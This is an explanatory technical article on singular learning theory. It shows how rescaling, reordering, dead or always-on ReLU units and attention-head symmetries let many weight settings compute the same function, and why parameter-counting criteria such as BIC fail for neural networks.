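# Why neural networks are highly singular: ReLU thresholds, surplus parameters and the role of degeneracy in learning

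## What does it mean for a neural network to be singular?

In statistics, a model is singular when its parameters can change without changing its predictions, so no amount of data could determine their values. Neural networks are an extreme case because many settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function, and many more compute nearly the same one. Standard statistical theory adds a fixed complexity penalty for each parameter, which gives wrong answers for neural networks.

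### Networks, parameters and functions

A feedforward network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers arriving from the layer before, adds a constant (its bias), applies a fixed nonlinear function and sends the result on through further weights. In a ReLU network the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With one hidden layer of m units and a single output, the whole network is

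f(x) = c + q₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + qₘ·ReLU(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Unit i has incoming weights wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and an outgoing weight qᵢ. The bias sets the threshold at which the unit switches on. The network's full list of parameters, θ, contains these numbers for every unit and the constant c, and has length d. A deeper network feeds the outputs of one such layer into the next.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. A common choice is the average squared difference between f(x) and the correct answer y. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, moves them all a small step downhill, and repeats. It adjusts the parameters, but the function they produce is what matters when the network is used. In *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning*, Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues (2025) describe the same minimisation problem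 in both parameter space and function space, and note that the map from parameters to functions is typically nonlinear and not one-to-one.

The fibre of a function is the set of all parameter settings that compute it. If every fibre contains a single point, the function determines the parameters and the model is called identifiable. ReLU networks are far from identifiable, and the dimension of the fibre varies across parameter space. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*. Their network has one input, two hidden units and one output, which also passes through a ReLU, and it has seven parameters in total. For some settings, its graph is flat and then bends upward at two places. Five numbers describe this graph completely: two bend points, two slopes and the height of the flat part. The fibre through such a setting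 therefore has 7 − 5 = 2 dimensions. With other choices of sign for the parameters, the graph is zero up to a single bend and a straight line after it. Two numbers describe this graph, so the fibre has five dimensions.

### Regular and singular models

The statistical definitions apply to probability distributions, so we need to express the network as one. We usually do this by assuming that y equals f(x) plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, here with variance 1. Each θ then gives a distribution p(y|x, θ), and minimising squared error is the same as maximising the likelihood of the data.

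The Kullback-Leibler divergence K(θ) measures how far this distribution is from the true one. It is the average, over data from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's, and it is zero exactly when the two distributions agree. With Gaussian noise, it is half the mean squared difference between f(x) and the true function. Up to a constant factor, this equals the loss minus the part due to unavoidable noise.

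The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters. Its (i, j) entry is the average of ∂log p/∂θᵢ times ∂log p/∂θⱼ. For the Gaussian model, this reduces to the average over inputs of ∂f/∂θᵢ times ∂f/∂θⱼ. If moving the parameters in some direction leaves the output unchanged to first order at every input, the matrix has a zero eigenvalue in that direction, so its determinant is zero and it has no inverse.

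Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, call a model regular if it is identifiable and its Fisher matrix is invertible everywhere, and singular otherwise. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) uses only the Fisher matrix condition. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, applies the terms to a model paired with a true distribution, and calls the pair regular when the expected loss has one minimum with positive curvature in every direction. The choice of definition hardly matters for ReLU networks, because Murfet and colleagues show that the Fisher matrix is not invertible at any nontrivial setting of the weights.

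A straight line with noise, y = a + bx, is a regular model. Different pairs (a, b) give different lines, and two distinct input values are enough to tell them apart.

### The smallest example

Take one unit with no bias, f(x) = q·ReLU(wx), and let the target be ReLU(x). There are two parameters. When w is positive it slides out of the ReLU, so f(x) = wq·ReLU(x), and the gap between network and target is (wq − 1)·ReLU(x). Squaring and averaging over the inputs gives a loss proportional to

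(wq − 1)²,

with a constant that depends only on how the inputs are spread. (When w is negative the unit responds to the wrong half of the inputs, and the loss never gets to zero.)

The minima are all the points with wq = 1, which form a smooth curve, one branch of a hyperbola, through points such as (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 1/10). Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one does not change the function. Gradient descent from different starting points ends at different points on the curve, and no test of the network's outputs could distinguish them.

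At the point (w, q) = (a, 1/a), the matrix of second derivatives of the loss is proportional to the matrix with rows (1/a², 1) and (1, a²). Its determinant is (1/a²)·a² − 1·1 = 0, so the loss has zero curvature in one direction, which runs along the curve. In the perpendicular direction, the loss rises with a curvature proportional to a² + 1/a². This sum is 2 at a = 1 and about 100 at a = 10, so the curvature is about fifty times greater at the second point, although the network computes the same function at both.

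The Fisher matrix is degenerate away from the minima too. The derivative of f is q·ReLU(x) with respect to w and w·ReLU(x) with respect to q. Both are multiples of ReLU(x), so some nontrivial linear combination of them is always zero. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) notes that the Fisher matrix equals the second-derivative matrix of K at the minima whenever the model can reproduce the truth exactly. Elsewhere the two matrices can differ.

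### Copies, valleys and crossings

Discussions of singular networks often run together three situations that have quite different consequences.

The mildest case is a solution that comes in separate copies. One example is f(x) = ReLU(x − s) + ReLU(x − t), where training can change only the thresholds s and t, and their true values are 1 and 2. Swapping the units gives the same function, so the loss has two minima, (1, 2) and (2, 1), each at the bottom of an ordinary bowl. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 3, the Fisher matrix at (1, 2) has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3). Its determinant is 1/9, so it is invertible. The model is not identifiable and therefore fails the definition of a regular model, but this is a technicality, because requiring s to be smaller than t removes the copy and still allows the true function.

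If tanh (a smooth S-shaped curve) replaces the ReLU, the function generally determines the parameters up to a finite set of swaps and sign flips, a result that Grigsby and colleagues trace to earlier work. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, similarly prove that when the activation is a generic polynomial of high degree, almost every function the network can compute comes from only finitely many parameter settings. But a tanh unit whose outgoing weight is zero can have any incoming weights without changing the function, so tanh networks are also singular models, though not at every point.

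A valley such as wq = 1 is more serious, because no rule about the order of the units removes it. The Fisher matrix has no inverse anywhere along it. Still, the geometry of a valley is simple. In suitable coordinates (here the product wq and the position along the curve), the loss is an ordinary parabola in the first coordinate and does not depend on the second. The single parameter wq is enough to describe the model in full.

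Valleys can also cross, as happens when the same one-unit network has the zero function as its target and its inputs are spread symmetrically around zero. The loss is then proportional to w²q², so it is zero along the whole w-axis and the whole q-axis, two valleys that meet at the origin. Elsewhere on either axis, there is one flat direction and one curved direction, as in an ordinary valley. At the origin, every second derivative is zero, and along the diagonal w = q = t the loss grows only in proportion to t⁴. No smooth change of coordinates turns this point into part of an ordinary valley. The crossing appears because the target can be fit without the unit, which is common in large networks.

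A geometer uses "singularity" only for points like this one, where a set stops being a smooth curve or surface because it crosses itself or has a corner or cusp. The curve wq = 1 has no such points. A statistician calls both the valley and the crossing singular, because the Fisher matrix is not invertible at either. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) describe how the two meanings overlap in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, which studies networks whose activation is a power such as z³. Every parameter setting in these networks is singular in the statistician's sense, but at certain settings, which they call the "most singular ones", the number of independent ways to alter the function drops further. Similarly, in the one-unit example, small parameter changes can, to first order, alter the function in one independent way at a typical point and in none at the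 origin.

Geometers also study a separate question, whether the set of functions a network can compute has singular points, such as corners or crossings. Shahverdi and colleagues warn that a singular Fisher matrix neither implies such points nor follows from them. For example, some convolutional networks (a type common in image recognition) have singular points in function space where the Fisher matrix is invertible.

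### What breaks

Much of classical statistics relies on Gaussian approximations. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior distribution over parameters is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the data. For a regular model with d parameters and a large number of examples n, the log-likelihood near its peak is close to an upside-down parabola, so the posterior is close to a Gaussian. This is called the Laplace approximation. The Gaussian has a width of order 1/√n in each of the d directions, so its volume is of order n^(−d/2) divided by the square root of the Fisher determinant.

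When the determinant is zero, that last factor is infinite and the formula has no meaning. In the one-unit example, the posterior is a ridge along wq = 1, and more data makes the ridge thinner but not shorter. Discrete copies cause a much smaller error. With two copies, the posterior has two bell-shaped peaks instead of one, and overlooking one of them misstates the logarithm of the total probability by log 2, however large n becomes.

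Murfet and colleagues tested the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian, on the final layers of ReLU networks with three inputs and artificial data. Its errors on new data were at least ten times those of the alternatives. The networks were tiny, but the theory had predicted that a Gaussian would work poorly for the last two layers together, where the model is singular.

Two widely used rules for choosing between models have the same problem. One is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty of (d/2)·log n to a model's loss on the data. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the bell's volume, so each parameter adds half of log n. For a network with a million parameters and a million training examples, the penalty is about 6.9 million, or 6.9 per example. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only log 10, about 2.3 per example. BIC would therefore rate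 a network that classified every image perfectly below one that guessed at random. Murfet and colleagues call the argument behind such ratings a mathematical error, since the approximation behind BIC holds only for regular models. In the one-unit example, the posterior narrows in only one of two directions, so the correct penalty is half of log n, while BIC's is log n. In general, a quantity called the learning coefficient replaces d/2.

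The Akaike information criterion (AIC) counts parameters in the same way but rests on a different calculation. Watanabe (2009) states in *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* that, for a regular model with noise variance σ², the expected error on new data is dσ²/2n above the noise floor and the expected training error is the same amount below it. Adding dσ²/n to the training error therefore gives a fair estimate of performance on new data, and AIC makes the equivalent correction. In a singular model, neither of these expected errors follows the formula in general.

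These penalties are wrong, but the correct ones could still be large. Rescaling a unit, as in the one-unit example, supplies one flat direction per unit. A unit that reads a 28 × 28 pixel image has 784 incoming weights, a bias and at least one outgoing weight, so rescaling makes at most one parameter in 786 redundant. This is enough to prove that ReLU networks are singular, but far too little to make the parameter count seriously misleading. If networks are *highly* singular, most of the redundancy must come from other sources.

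### Two meanings of "overparameterised"

Overparameterisation, an obvious possible cause of singularity, has two meanings. Researchers call a network overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to express the target function, and also when it has more parameters than training examples. Grigsby and colleagues use the second meaning. A model can meet either definition without meeting the other. The one-unit network has two parameters for a target that needs one, even if it is trained on a billion examples. A straight line fitted to a single data point has more parameters than examples, and infinitely many lines go through the point, but the model is regular and a second point at a different x removes the ambiguity. Degeneracy in the map from parameters to functions remains however much data is added, unlike degeneracy caused by scarce data.

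### Where the idea came from

Shun-ichi Amari, a Japanese mathematician who founded the geometric study of statistical models, treated the set of functions a network can compute as a curved space and, with colleagues, studied how learning behaves near its singular points. Sumio Watanabe studied the same problem using Bayesian statistics. The reference list of *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases* (2011) includes a 1995 conference paper of his on networks with singular Fisher matrices, papers from 2001 that bring in algebraic geometry, and the 2009 book that gave the resulting theory, now known as singular learning theory, its standard form. Deep learning developed largely without this theory, and Murfet, Wei and their co-authors remarked in their 2020 invitation to the subject that it had made little headway there. Researchers have since adapted its tools to networks trained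 by gradient methods, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) briefly surveys this work. The theorems remain Bayesian, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it a central open question whether their geometric account also predicts the solutions that gradient descent finds.

The next two questions are where a network's redundancy comes from, given that rescaling accounts for so little of it, and how that redundancy affects training and performance on new data.

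## Which changes of the weights never alter the function?

Some changes to the weights preserve a network's function whatever the weights' current values. These changes follow from the architecture, so one can list them before training and count exactly how much redundancy they create.

### Rescaling and reordering

For any positive number a, ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z), because multiplying z by a positive number never changes its sign. If a unit has incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights q, multiplying w and b by a makes its output a times as large on every input, and dividing q by a cancels the change before it reaches the next layer. The bias must be scaled too, because the unit switches on where w·x + b = 0, and scaling only w generally moves this boundary. Each unit can have its own factor, so m hidden units give m independent rescalings.

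The order of the units in a layer is also arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with all their weights and biases, leaves the function unchanged because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. A layer of m units has m! orderings, which for 100 units is about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷. These orderings give separate copies of one solution, like the two swapped thresholds in the earlier example, and add no flat directions.

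### Why rescaling makes every ReLU network singular

Rescaling a unit does not change f, so the derivative of f with respect to a is zero. As a rises from 1, the incoming weights change at the rate w, the bias at the rate b and the outgoing weights at the rate −q. The chain rule then gives, for every input,

w·∂f/∂w + b·∂f/∂b − q·∂f/∂q = 0.

This is easy to check by hand with one hidden layer and one output. When the unit is on, its output is z = w·x + b, and the three derivatives are qx, q and z. The left side is therefore q(w·x) + qb − qz, which is zero. When the unit is off, all three derivatives are zero. (Exactly at the threshold the derivatives with respect to w and b do not exist, but with continuously spread inputs this has probability zero.)

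Changing the unit's parameters in proportion to w, b and −q therefore leaves the output the same to first order at every input, so the Fisher matrix has no inverse. If the parameters are all zero, this gives no direction to move in, but changing any one of them leaves the unit's contribution at zero, so the matrix has rows of zeros and still has no inverse.

This argument holds for any data, any target function and a network of any size, as long as it has at least one hidden ReLU unit, at any depth.

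Rescaling and reordering the hidden units add little redundancy, so correcting for them barely changes the BIC penalty from the previous section. A small classifier of handwritten digits with 784 input pixels, 100 hidden ReLU units and 10 outputs has 78,400 + 100 + 1,000 + 10 = 79,510 parameters and 100 rescaling directions, or one for every 795 parameters. With 60,000 training images, the penalty would be about 437,000. Correcting for rescaling lowers it by about 550, and counting all 100! orderings of the hidden units lowers it by another 364, the logarithm of 100!.

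### Other activations and layers

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives a general rule that covers most of the known cases. If transforming an activation function's input is equivalent to applying some invertible transformation to its output, the next layer's weights can undo the change. Which transformations work depends on the activation function. For the activation z³, scaling the input by a scales the output by a³, so the outgoing weights must be divided by a³ to keep the function the same.

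Reordering the units in a layer preserves the function for any activation they all share, but *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that continuous rescaling fails for tanh and for the sigmoid, another S-shaped curve. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 100 tanh units has 2¹⁰⁰ sign choices for each ordering, but these choices are discrete and give no flat direction, so the proof above has no counterpart for tanh.

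Two linear layers with no activation between them are at the other extreme. The network computes W₂W₁x, and replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix G. With h units in the middle, G has h² independent entries, so there are h² redundant directions, compared with h for a ReLU layer.

Some layers discard information about the weights feeding them, so certain changes to those weights need no compensation elsewhere. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each unit's input over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying the incoming weights by a positive number has no effect. Other normalisation layers allow similar scalings. The softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, gives the same output if the same number is added to every score. If the digit classifier ends in a softmax, adding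 the same amount to all ten weights leaving a hidden unit, or to all ten output biases, therefore changes nothing. This adds 101 redundant directions to the 100 from rescaling, for a total of 201, or a quarter of one percent of the parameters.

### Attention heads

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, have attention layers that contain a linear pair. An attention head compares tokens (pieces of text), each represented by a vector of length E. The head multiplies token x by a matrix W_Q to get a query and token y by a matrix W_K to get a key, both of length D. Their score is the dot product (W_Q x)·(W_K y). A softmax turns the scores into weights for averaging a third set of vectors, the values. An output matrix then maps the average back to length E.

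The attention score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product. For any invertible D × D matrix S, replacing W_Q with SW_Q and W_K with (S⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves every score unchanged. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts D² redundant directions among the 2DE query-key parameters, a fraction of D/(2E). With E = 768 and D = 64, this is 4,096 out of 98,304, or about 4%. The value and output matrices have the same kind of redundancy, which adds another D² directions.

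With a single head as wide as the model, half of these parameters would be redundant. Splitting the same width among H heads cuts the redundant share to 1/(2H). Morrow suggests that this may be part of why multi-head attention works well, alongside the usual explanation that different heads can attend to different things. His experiments are small and test the algebra, so they don't settle whether this suggestion is right. He also shows that a bias added to the keys has no effect, because it shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount and the softmax removes the shift.

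Many current models have even less of this redundancy because they use rotary position encoding, which encodes the distance between two tokens by rotating their queries and keys through angles that depend on position. The rotation acts separately on D/2 planes and sits between the query and key matrices, so S now cancels only if it commutes with every rotation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives that S can then only rotate and scale each plane separately. This leaves two free numbers per plane, or D in total, so a head with D = 64 has 64 such directions instead of 4,096. The older sinusoidal encoding only adds a fixed vector to each token before attention starts, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that it leaves the symmetries unchanged.

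In grouped-query attention, another common design, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so all the heads in a group must use the same S. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains this for rotations, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) for simple rescalings. The table shows the consequences for one attention layer with E = 768 and twelve query heads of width 64, without biases. The grouped versions have four sets of keys and values.

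| Design | Weights in the layer | Redundant directions, query-key | Redundant directions, value-output | Redundant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2,359,296 | 49,152 | 49,152 | 4.2% |
| Rotary | 2,359,296 | 768 | 49,152 | 2.1% |
| Grouped | 1,572,864 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 2.1% |
| Rotary and grouped | 1,572,864 | 256 | 16,384 | 1.1% |

*GaugeQuant* (2026) uses the remaining value-output freedom to rotate values so that a model's numbers are easier to store at low precision. It does not use the query-key rotations that rotary encoding permits, because there are too few of them to help.

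Rotary attention has fewer symmetries than plain attention with the same number of parameters, so its class of functions has a higher dimension. Tran and colleagues argue that the class is strictly larger, but it does not contain the plain class, because a rotary head's scores always depend on the distance between tokens and so cannot match those of a plain head, whose scores do not depend on it.

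The feed-forward layers of recent transformers often use a gated design called SwiGLU. Each hidden unit multiplies a plain weighted sum of its inputs by another weighted sum passed through SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. SiLU is not homogeneous, so the weights inside it cannot be rescaled without changing the function. As *Dead-Direction Conditioners* notes, the weights in the plain sum can be rescaled if the outgoing weights are divided by the same factor. Each gated unit therefore has one rescaling direction, as a ReLU unit does, but the factor can also be negative.

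Another symmetry involves the whole transformer. Its layers all read from and add to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, if the model normalises this vector only by its overall size, rotating the stream everywhere and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match leaves the function unchanged. At width 768, this gives 294,528 directions in which the weights can change. That is about a third of one percent of the roughly 85 million weights in the layers of a standard twelve-layer model.

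Morrow compares his count with experiments on the "lottery ticket hypothesis", in which small parts of a network, trained alone, do as well as the whole. Those experiments suggest that 10 to 20% of the weights are enough, but by his count about 90% of attention parameters have some effect on the output. He concludes that if redundancy explains the experiments, most of its sources have not yet been found.

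### When are there no others?

A longer list of symmetries might close that gap, so it matters whether the list is complete. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, and neither has a unit that could be removed without changing that function, then they differ only by reordering and sign flips. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu review this result in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, along with a 1993 extension to deeper tanh networks by Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen. The extension considers only smooth (strictly, analytic) transformations that preserve the function at every parameter setting.

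Petzka and colleagues then settle the question for networks with one hidden ReLU layer and a single output. They first remove units that contribute nothing or only a constant, and merge any two units that switch on at the same boundary and in the same direction. After that, reordering and rescaling units are the only changes of the weights that never alter the function, provided that two conditions hold. First, no two units may share a boundary, even in opposite directions. Such a pair can act as a linear unit, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

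The second condition excludes sets of units whose weighted inputs, without the ReLU, add up to a constant. A simple case is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x).

Both sides bend at 0 and at 1, but the units on the right are active in the opposite direction, so rescaling by positive factors cannot turn one version into the other.

These theorems bear on whether individual units mean anything. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a notebook page written from a statistician's point of view, compares networks to factor models, where data cannot distinguish one set of underlying factors from a rotated set. Its hunch is that the same may be true of networks, in which case a unit that responds to one person's face might have no counterpart in an equivalent network. The hunch is correct for linear layers and for the individual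 coordinates of a query in plain attention. It is wrong for one hidden ReLU layer, outside the exceptional cases, because every equivalent network of the same size has the same units, though their order and scale may differ.

Tran and colleagues report that reordering the heads and applying the invertible matrices described above are the only symmetries of attention, as long as the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product. They prove a matching theorem for rotary encoding. Both theorems concern a single attention layer, and they say that no complete account yet exists for the layers of a deep model together.

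The question is harder to answer for deep ReLU networks. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, study the folds in the graph of a network's function, where some unit switches on or off. First-layer folds run straight across the input space, while later ones can bend where they cross earlier folds. If there are enough crossings, the pattern shows which fold belongs to which layer, and one can then recover the weights up to the order and scale of the units.

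Their theorem concerns networks with one output whose layers never get wider. It shows that each such architecture has at least one network whose only general equivalents are reordered and rescaled copies, where "general" is their term for a property that excludes degenerate networks. Almost all networks are general, but the theorem does not show that almost all are identifiable.

Many deep networks have further symmetries. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), by David Rolnick and Konrad Kording, shows that such networks fill a region of parameter space with positive volume, so randomly drawn weights can produce one. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023), by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, proves that networks without further symmetries also fill a positive volume, provided no layer is narrower than the input. Its experiments on randomly initialised networks suggest that the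 chance of having no further symmetries falls towards zero as depth increases, and rises towards one as the width and the number of inputs grow together. The further symmetries come largely from units that are off for some or all inputs.

### Do separately trained networks differ only by symmetries?

If symmetries accounted for the differences between separately trained networks, undoing them would bring the networks together. Tran and colleagues tested this on transformers. They reset part of a trained model, retrained that part from different random starts, and aligned the results by matching attention heads and then fitting the matrices inside them. They then moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured how far the loss rose above a linear interpolation between its values at the two ends.

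When they reset only the first attention layer of small six-layer models, full alignment cut this barrier to roughly 7 to 12% of its original height. Matching the heads without aligning their insides left most of the barrier in nearly every case, so the continuous symmetries mattered. However, when they retrained whole models on large datasets such as ImageNet and WikiText-103, the barrier remained for every order of heads they tried. The networks may differ in ways that no symmetry accounts for, or the alignment may have been poor. According to the paper, there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best one.

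### Why "almost every" leaves the question open

For tanh networks, single ReLU layers and attention layers, the exceptions to the theorems have zero volume, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one. But training moves the weights towards low loss, and when a task needs fewer units than the network has, these exceptions are among the best solutions.

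Nor does a network have to land exactly on an exception to behave like one. Petzka and colleagues remark that degenerate cases can still have effects when they hold only approximately, and a small calculation shows how strong these can be. Take

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − s) + 2·ReLU(x − t),

with thresholds s and t that are 0.01 apart. This network meets all the conditions of the one-layer theorem. Changing the outgoing weights from 2 and 2 to 3 and 1 alters the output by at most 0.01 at any input. If the first setting is the truth and the noise has variance 1, the expected log-likelihood falls by at most 0.00005 per example. It would take at least 20,000 examples to lower it by 1 in total, so with a few thousand examples the two settings are practically indistinguishable.

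## How do ReLU thresholds add further ways to write the same function?

A ReLU unit outputs zero below its threshold and is linear above it, so its only nonlinearity is the fold where the two parts meet. If the fold lies outside the range of the inputs, or where the next layer is off, some parameters can change in ways other than rescaling and reordering without changing the network's function. Grigsby and colleagues (2023) call this extra freedom hidden symmetry. It exists only in some regions of parameter space, so the same architecture can have a great deal of it at one parameter setting and none at another.

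Most of the examples below use a single input x between −2 and 2.

### Units that never switch on

Consider f(x) = ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(x − 5) for inputs between −2 and 2. The second unit outputs zero unless x exceeds 5, so it is dead on this range and the network computes ReLU(x). The unit's outgoing weight q can therefore take any value. Its incoming weight w and bias b can also vary as long as b ≤ −2|w|, because the largest value of wx + b on this range is 2|w| + b. The settings that satisfy this condition fill a solid wedge in the three-dimensional space of (w, b, q), whereas rescaling only moves the three numbers along a curve.

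This depends on the bounded range. If x can be any real number, a unit with a non-zero incoming weight w is on over an entire half-line, whatever its bias. A unit that reads the input directly is dead for every x only if w is exactly zero and its bias is zero or less, and then the slightest change to w switches it on for inputs far enough from zero in one direction.

In deeper layers, however, a unit can be off for every input to the network, bounded or not, because its own inputs come out of other ReLUs and are never negative. For example, a second-layer unit that computes ReLU(−2a₁ − 3a₂ − 1) from the first-layer outputs a₁ and a₂ is always off, and it stays off if its weights change a little. Grigsby and colleagues call such a unit stably unactivated. Pixel values are usually non-negative too, so the first layer of an image classifier can contain dead units for the same reason.

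A dead unit frees far more parameters than rescaling does. In the digit classifier from the previous section, rescaling makes one of a hidden unit's 795 parameters redundant. If the unit is dead on every image, all 795 are free within a region. Ten dead units out of the hundred would free 7,950 parameters, a tenth of the network. (They would also get no gradient, which matters for training and comes up in a later section.)

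Sometimes two units both contribute to the output but are never on at the same time. For example, if a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(−x), the second-layer unit ReLU(w·a₁ + a₂ − 1) equals ReLU(−x − 1) for every w ≤ 0. This unit is on only when x is below −1, where a₁ is zero, so the single weight w can vary within w ≤ 0 without changing the function.

### Units that never switch off

Now take f(x) = ReLU(x + 3) + ReLU(2x + 5). Between −2 and 2 both units receive at least 1, so both are always on and f(x) = 3x + 8. With an output constant c, the network has seven parameters, and as long as both units stay on they only have to satisfy two equations:

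q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ = 3 and q₁b₁ + q₂b₂ + c = 8.

That leaves five free directions, and rescaling accounts for two of them. One unit is also unnecessary, since 3·ReLU(x + 3) − 1 gives the same line.

Different weights can give the same function when units are always on, even if every unit is needed. Suppose a layer receives two non-negative numbers, a₁ and a₂, and has to pass both on unchanged. Two units can do this by copying one number each. They can also compute u₁ = a₁ + a₂ and u₂ = a₁ + 2a₂, from which the output weights recover a₁ = 2u₁ − u₂ and a₂ = u₂ − u₁. A single unit would not be enough, because both outputs would then vary in proportion to the same number.

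In general, k always-on units behave like the hidden layer of a linear network. Any invertible k × k matrix can mix them without changing the function, provided that they all stay on and the outgoing weights apply the inverse. Their biases can also change while the units stay on, because the output bias can cancel the constant this adds to the output. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) find k² free directions beyond rescaling when k is smaller than both the number of inputs to the layer and the number of outputs.

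For the digit classifier, ten always-on units would have 110 free directions, including their ten rescalings, far fewer than the 7,950 of ten dead units. But a linear map to ten outputs never needs more than ten units, so each always-on unit after the tenth adds 795 free directions, as many as a dead unit.

### Turning a unit round

Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias leaves its fold in place but makes the unit active on the other side. The identity

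ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z)

gives the difference, a linear term z. The reversal leaves the function unchanged if something else in the network supplies that term.

Other reversed units can do it. In

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 = ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1),

the two linear terms are x − 1 and −x − 1. They add up to −2, which the constant cancels. Both sides have folds at −1 and 1 and equal 2 between them, but on the left both units are off in the middle, while on the right both are on and their slopes cancel. The ramp in the previous section worked in the same way. This equality holds on the whole line, but it needs an exact balance: the products of incoming and outgoing weights must add up to zero over the reversed units. If one outgoing weight on the left is 1.01 instead of 1, a slope of 0.01 remains, and reversing both units gives only approximately the same function.

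An always-on unit can supply the linear term without any such coincidence. Between −2 and 2,

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x + 3) = ReLU(1 − x) + 2·ReLU(x + 3) − 4.

In this example, doubling the always-on unit's outgoing weight compensated for reversing the first unit. Gegenfurtner and colleagues work out when such reversals are possible for a layer whose inputs are non-negative and whose weights have no accidental alignments. If the layer has fewer always-on units than inputs and fewer than outputs, none of the other units can be reversed. If it has exactly as many always-on units as inputs, and at least that many outputs, every unit with a fold can be reversed independently. Ten such units then have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, each with its own continuous family of matching always-on units.

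### Folds that the next layer hides

A fold can lie well inside the input range and still leave no trace in the function. Put one unit in each of two layers:

ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) = ReLU(x − 1).

The first unit folds at 0, but the second is off until the first reaches 1, so the graph bends only at x = 1. The hidden fold can move if the second bias moves with it:

ReLU(ReLU(x − s) − (1 − s)) = ReLU(x − 1) for every s ≤ 1.

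This holds for all real x. If s exceeds 1, the second bias becomes positive and the second unit is on where it should be off.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a condition on signs under which wider layers can do the same. Every second-layer unit must have a positive weight from the unit with the hidden fold, no positive weight from any other first-layer unit, and no positive bias. Then no second-layer unit can switch on until that first-layer unit is past its threshold. Raising the first-layer unit's bias by t leaves the network's function unchanged as long as each second-layer bias falls by t times the connecting weight and none becomes positive.

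With just one unit in the second layer, the hidden fold can change direction too. For two inputs x₁ and x₂,

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1).

At (5, 2) both sides equal 2, and at (5, −2) both equal 4. The left side has a hidden fold along x₁ = 0, and the right side has one along x₁ = x₂. A second unit in the second layer would usually rule this out, because its visible folds would fix the direction of the hidden one.

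It may even be unclear which layer made a visible fold. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, give the example

min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)),

whose graph has three folds meeting at the point (1, 0). They write down three networks that compute it, and in each a different one of the three folds comes from the first layer. Two of these networks have two units in their second layer and the other has only one. Recovering a network from its folds, as in the work of Phuong and Lampert, depends on telling early folds from late ones. It fails here because the weights line up exactly, which almost no randomly drawn weights would do.

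Finally, an early layer may send the next one such a limited set of values that different weights there have the same effect. Let a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(x − 1). Whenever both are on, a₂ is exactly a₁ − 1. A second-layer unit that should output ReLU(x − 3) can therefore read a₁, or a₂, or a mixture:

ReLU(p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₂ − 2 − p) = ReLU(x − 3) for every p from 0 to 1.

Grigsby and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the values that reach a unit while it is on all lie in a flat slice of the space of possible values, the unit's boundary can usually rotate about its intersection with that slice without changing the function.

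### Which inputs count?

A unit such as ReLU(x − 5) is redundant for inputs between −2 and 2 but not for all real inputs, so we have to specify the inputs on which two networks agree. Zhao and colleagues note that one can define a parameter symmetry over all possible data, a subset or a particular distribution.

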